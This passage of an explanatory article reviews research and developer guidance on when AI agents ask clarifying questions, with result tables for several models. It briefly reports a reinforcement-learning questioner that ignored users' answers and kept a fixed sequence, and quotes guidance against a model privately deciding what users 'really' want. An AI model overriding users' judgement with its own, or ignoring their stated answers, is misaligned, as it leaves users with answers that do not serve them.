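| DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, two models trained specifically for research, hardly ever asked clarifying questions. Their training may have taught them to answer every question with a report, though the study did not test this.

In three of the four conditions, answers with stated assumptions lost more quality than answers from agents that didn't notice the gap. Stating an assumption may not be the cause. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when the question is hard to interpret, and that they would have done badly on those questions anyway. A fairer test would give an agent the same incomplete question twice and tell it to state its assumptions on only one of the attempts.

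The scoring also leaves out the main benefit of stating an assumption. A user who reads "I have assumed you mean bleeding in the lungs" can correct the agent at once, but the scores cover only the first answer, so they don't measure whether users would have ended up better or worse off.

### What a question buys on a long task

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, did let agents ask for missing information. They removed details from workplace, coding and tool-use tasks to make 285 incomplete versions, then ran agents on each version several times to see whether the missing details mattered. They classed a gap as benign if agents always filled it in correctly and as critical if every attempt failed. Another language model played the user and revealed the missing information only if the agent asked about it.

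The table below shows results for 100 incomplete tool-use tasks. Each model had three attempts at each task and succeeded if any attempt did. The question totals are approximate because most are calculated from other reported figures. The last column assumes that each question takes two minutes to answer.

| Model | Success without asking | Success with asking | Questions | Minutes of questions per extra success |
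|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 78% | 207 | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 72% | 162 | 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 74% | 484 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 71% | 186 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 65% | 139 | 13 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points, but GPT-5.2 asked about two and a half times as many questions. If each question takes two minutes, asking would save Sonnet's users time overall if a failed task lost them more than about 12 minutes. For GPT-5.2's users, the threshold would be about 30 minutes. Pu and colleagues state the same principle, that an agent should ask when the information is worth more than the interruption, but they do not assign a value to the user's time.

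Asking questions often looked more worthwhile on the coding tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its runs, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet asked in 11% and stayed at 79%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Agents responded to what they were told about the user's time. When the instructions described the user as a busy executive, Sonnet asked 124 questions and completed 16.7 percentage points more of the steps in the tool-use tasks than it did without asking. When they described a supervisor sitting beside it and waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. The extra 142 questions added about 9 points, roughly half as much per question as in the busy-executive case, which is consistent with the model asking its most useful questions first.

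Sonnet also asked more questions about critical gaps than benign ones. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file", agents often made a confident wrong assumption, but deleting the detail altogether could make the gap easier to notice.

These tests probably make asking look more useful than it would be in everyday work. The researchers chose the mix of gaps, about 42% of which were critical, and the simulated user always knew the answer. A real agent would sometimes ask people who don't care or haven't decided.

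### Choosing the question

When many details are missing, a model can't ask about all of them. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied which ones to ask about. Each simulated user had a problem to solve and a few preferences about the explanation, such as a conversational tone or formal definitions. A system could ask the user five questions before another model wrote the answer. Users could also reply "no strong preference", so the system could learn that they didn't care.

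Their method, CAPE, starts from complete records of other users' preferences and learns which ones tend to occur together. It treats each new user as having an unknown type, z, and chooses the question c whose answer v should reduce its uncertainty about z the most:

information gain = H(z) − average of H(z | answer v to question c)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the average is over the answers the user might give. All the terms depend on the user's earlier answers. For example, CAPE might ask about formal definitions next if the user rejects a conversational tone, or about humour if the user welcomes it. After five answers, it predicts the remaining preferences, including those it never asked about.

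For comparison, Bose and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model to ask questions, rewarding only the final answer. In one medical example, it asked eight users with entirely different preferences the same first three questions, about hands-on verification, storytelling and error prevention, though none of the users cared about any of these. Four of the five questions in each conversation got the reply "no strong preference", yet the model kept to its sequence. On mathematics problems, it never changed its next question in response to an answer.

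A model can ask many questions and still treat all users alike, which is another form of the single best guess. Training didn't reward individual questions, so it gave no signal about which ones had helped, and the model learned a sequence that worked acceptably on average.

The table scores each method from 0, for an answer written with no knowledge of the user's preferences, to 100, for one written with complete knowledge:

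| Problems | Average preferences, no questions | Reinforcement learning | CAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 73.2 | 71.4 | 77.4 |
| Mathematics | 74.3 | 76.2 | 80.1 |
| Social situations | 82.1 | 71.3 | 87.3 |
| Common sense | 72.4 | 55.2 | 78.2 |

Assuming that everyone had average preferences worked surprisingly well, even though it meant asking users nothing. It did about as well as the reinforcement-learning system on medicine and mathematics and much better on the other two sets. CAPE asked each user five questions and beat it by only 4 to 6 points. Whether that gain is worth it depends on how long the questions take to answer. Ticking a box about tone takes seconds, but five two-minute questions would take longer than many people spend reading the answer.

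Most of CAPE's gain also came from its inferences rather than its choice of questions. Five questions that CAPE chose closed 24% of the gap between assuming average preferences and knowing the user's preferences completely, while five random ones closed 21%. The users were simulated and answered consistently, which real people often don't.

Asking questions can also make answers worse, which the simple rule for asking doesn't account for. Bose and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which 29% of leading models' attempts to learn users' preferences led to answers that suited the users less well than a generic answer.

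### What developers ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish guidance on how their models should treat unstated wishes. OpenAI revised its guidance, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that follows instructions only literally, because it fails in cases the user didn't anticipate. OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because it replaces the user's judgement with its own. For example, the model may point out that a user might later regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of regret as a decision the user has already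 made.

This guidance applies most clearly to users who haven't thought about something. The model can raise it and let the user decide. Mowshowitz says that when a request is ambiguous, the model should cover all the possibilities if it can. It should check with the user if it suspects they would not endorse the request on reflection, and otherwise ask for clarification or offer safer alternatives as needed.

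Covering every possibility also has a drawback. Wen and colleagues took a question about the nets a particular fungus uses to trap worms and replaced the fungus's name with "a fungus". DR Tulu's answer then covered two kinds of fungus, and its score for the original question fell from 0.75 to 0.25.

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revised Spec has a new subsection on how past conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's view of what a user wants. Mowshowitz adds that the model should not overgeneralise from this context or let it override details in the request. Used carefully, the context could help with the problem of the single best guess. For example, a user whose earlier documents all use *tú* probably wants it again, though perhaps not in a letter to a court.

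Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, takes a similar position with more everyday examples. It asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so a single word would be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content rewritten, so major changes would be too liberal.

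The constitution also covers standards that users would not think to mention even if asked about their goals. For example, a programmer probably wants Claude to stay in the programming language they are already using. This is the clearest case of silence meaning "the usual", but the user's own project determines what is usual, so a model would be wrong to switch to Python because most people use it.

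Both companies want their models to ask when a request is genuinely unclear, and neither sets a numerical threshold. Anthropic notes that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, and suggests that Claude find ways to ask without stopping work, or make choices that are clear and easy to reverse. It considers the case for pausing strongest just before a potentially destructive action. This fits the rule for asking, because an irreversible mistake makes L large and a note about the assumption nearly useless.

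The two documents differ more in style than in what they ask for here. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, while the constitution emphasises character and virtue. Both describe what developers want, and a model may not behave that way. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.
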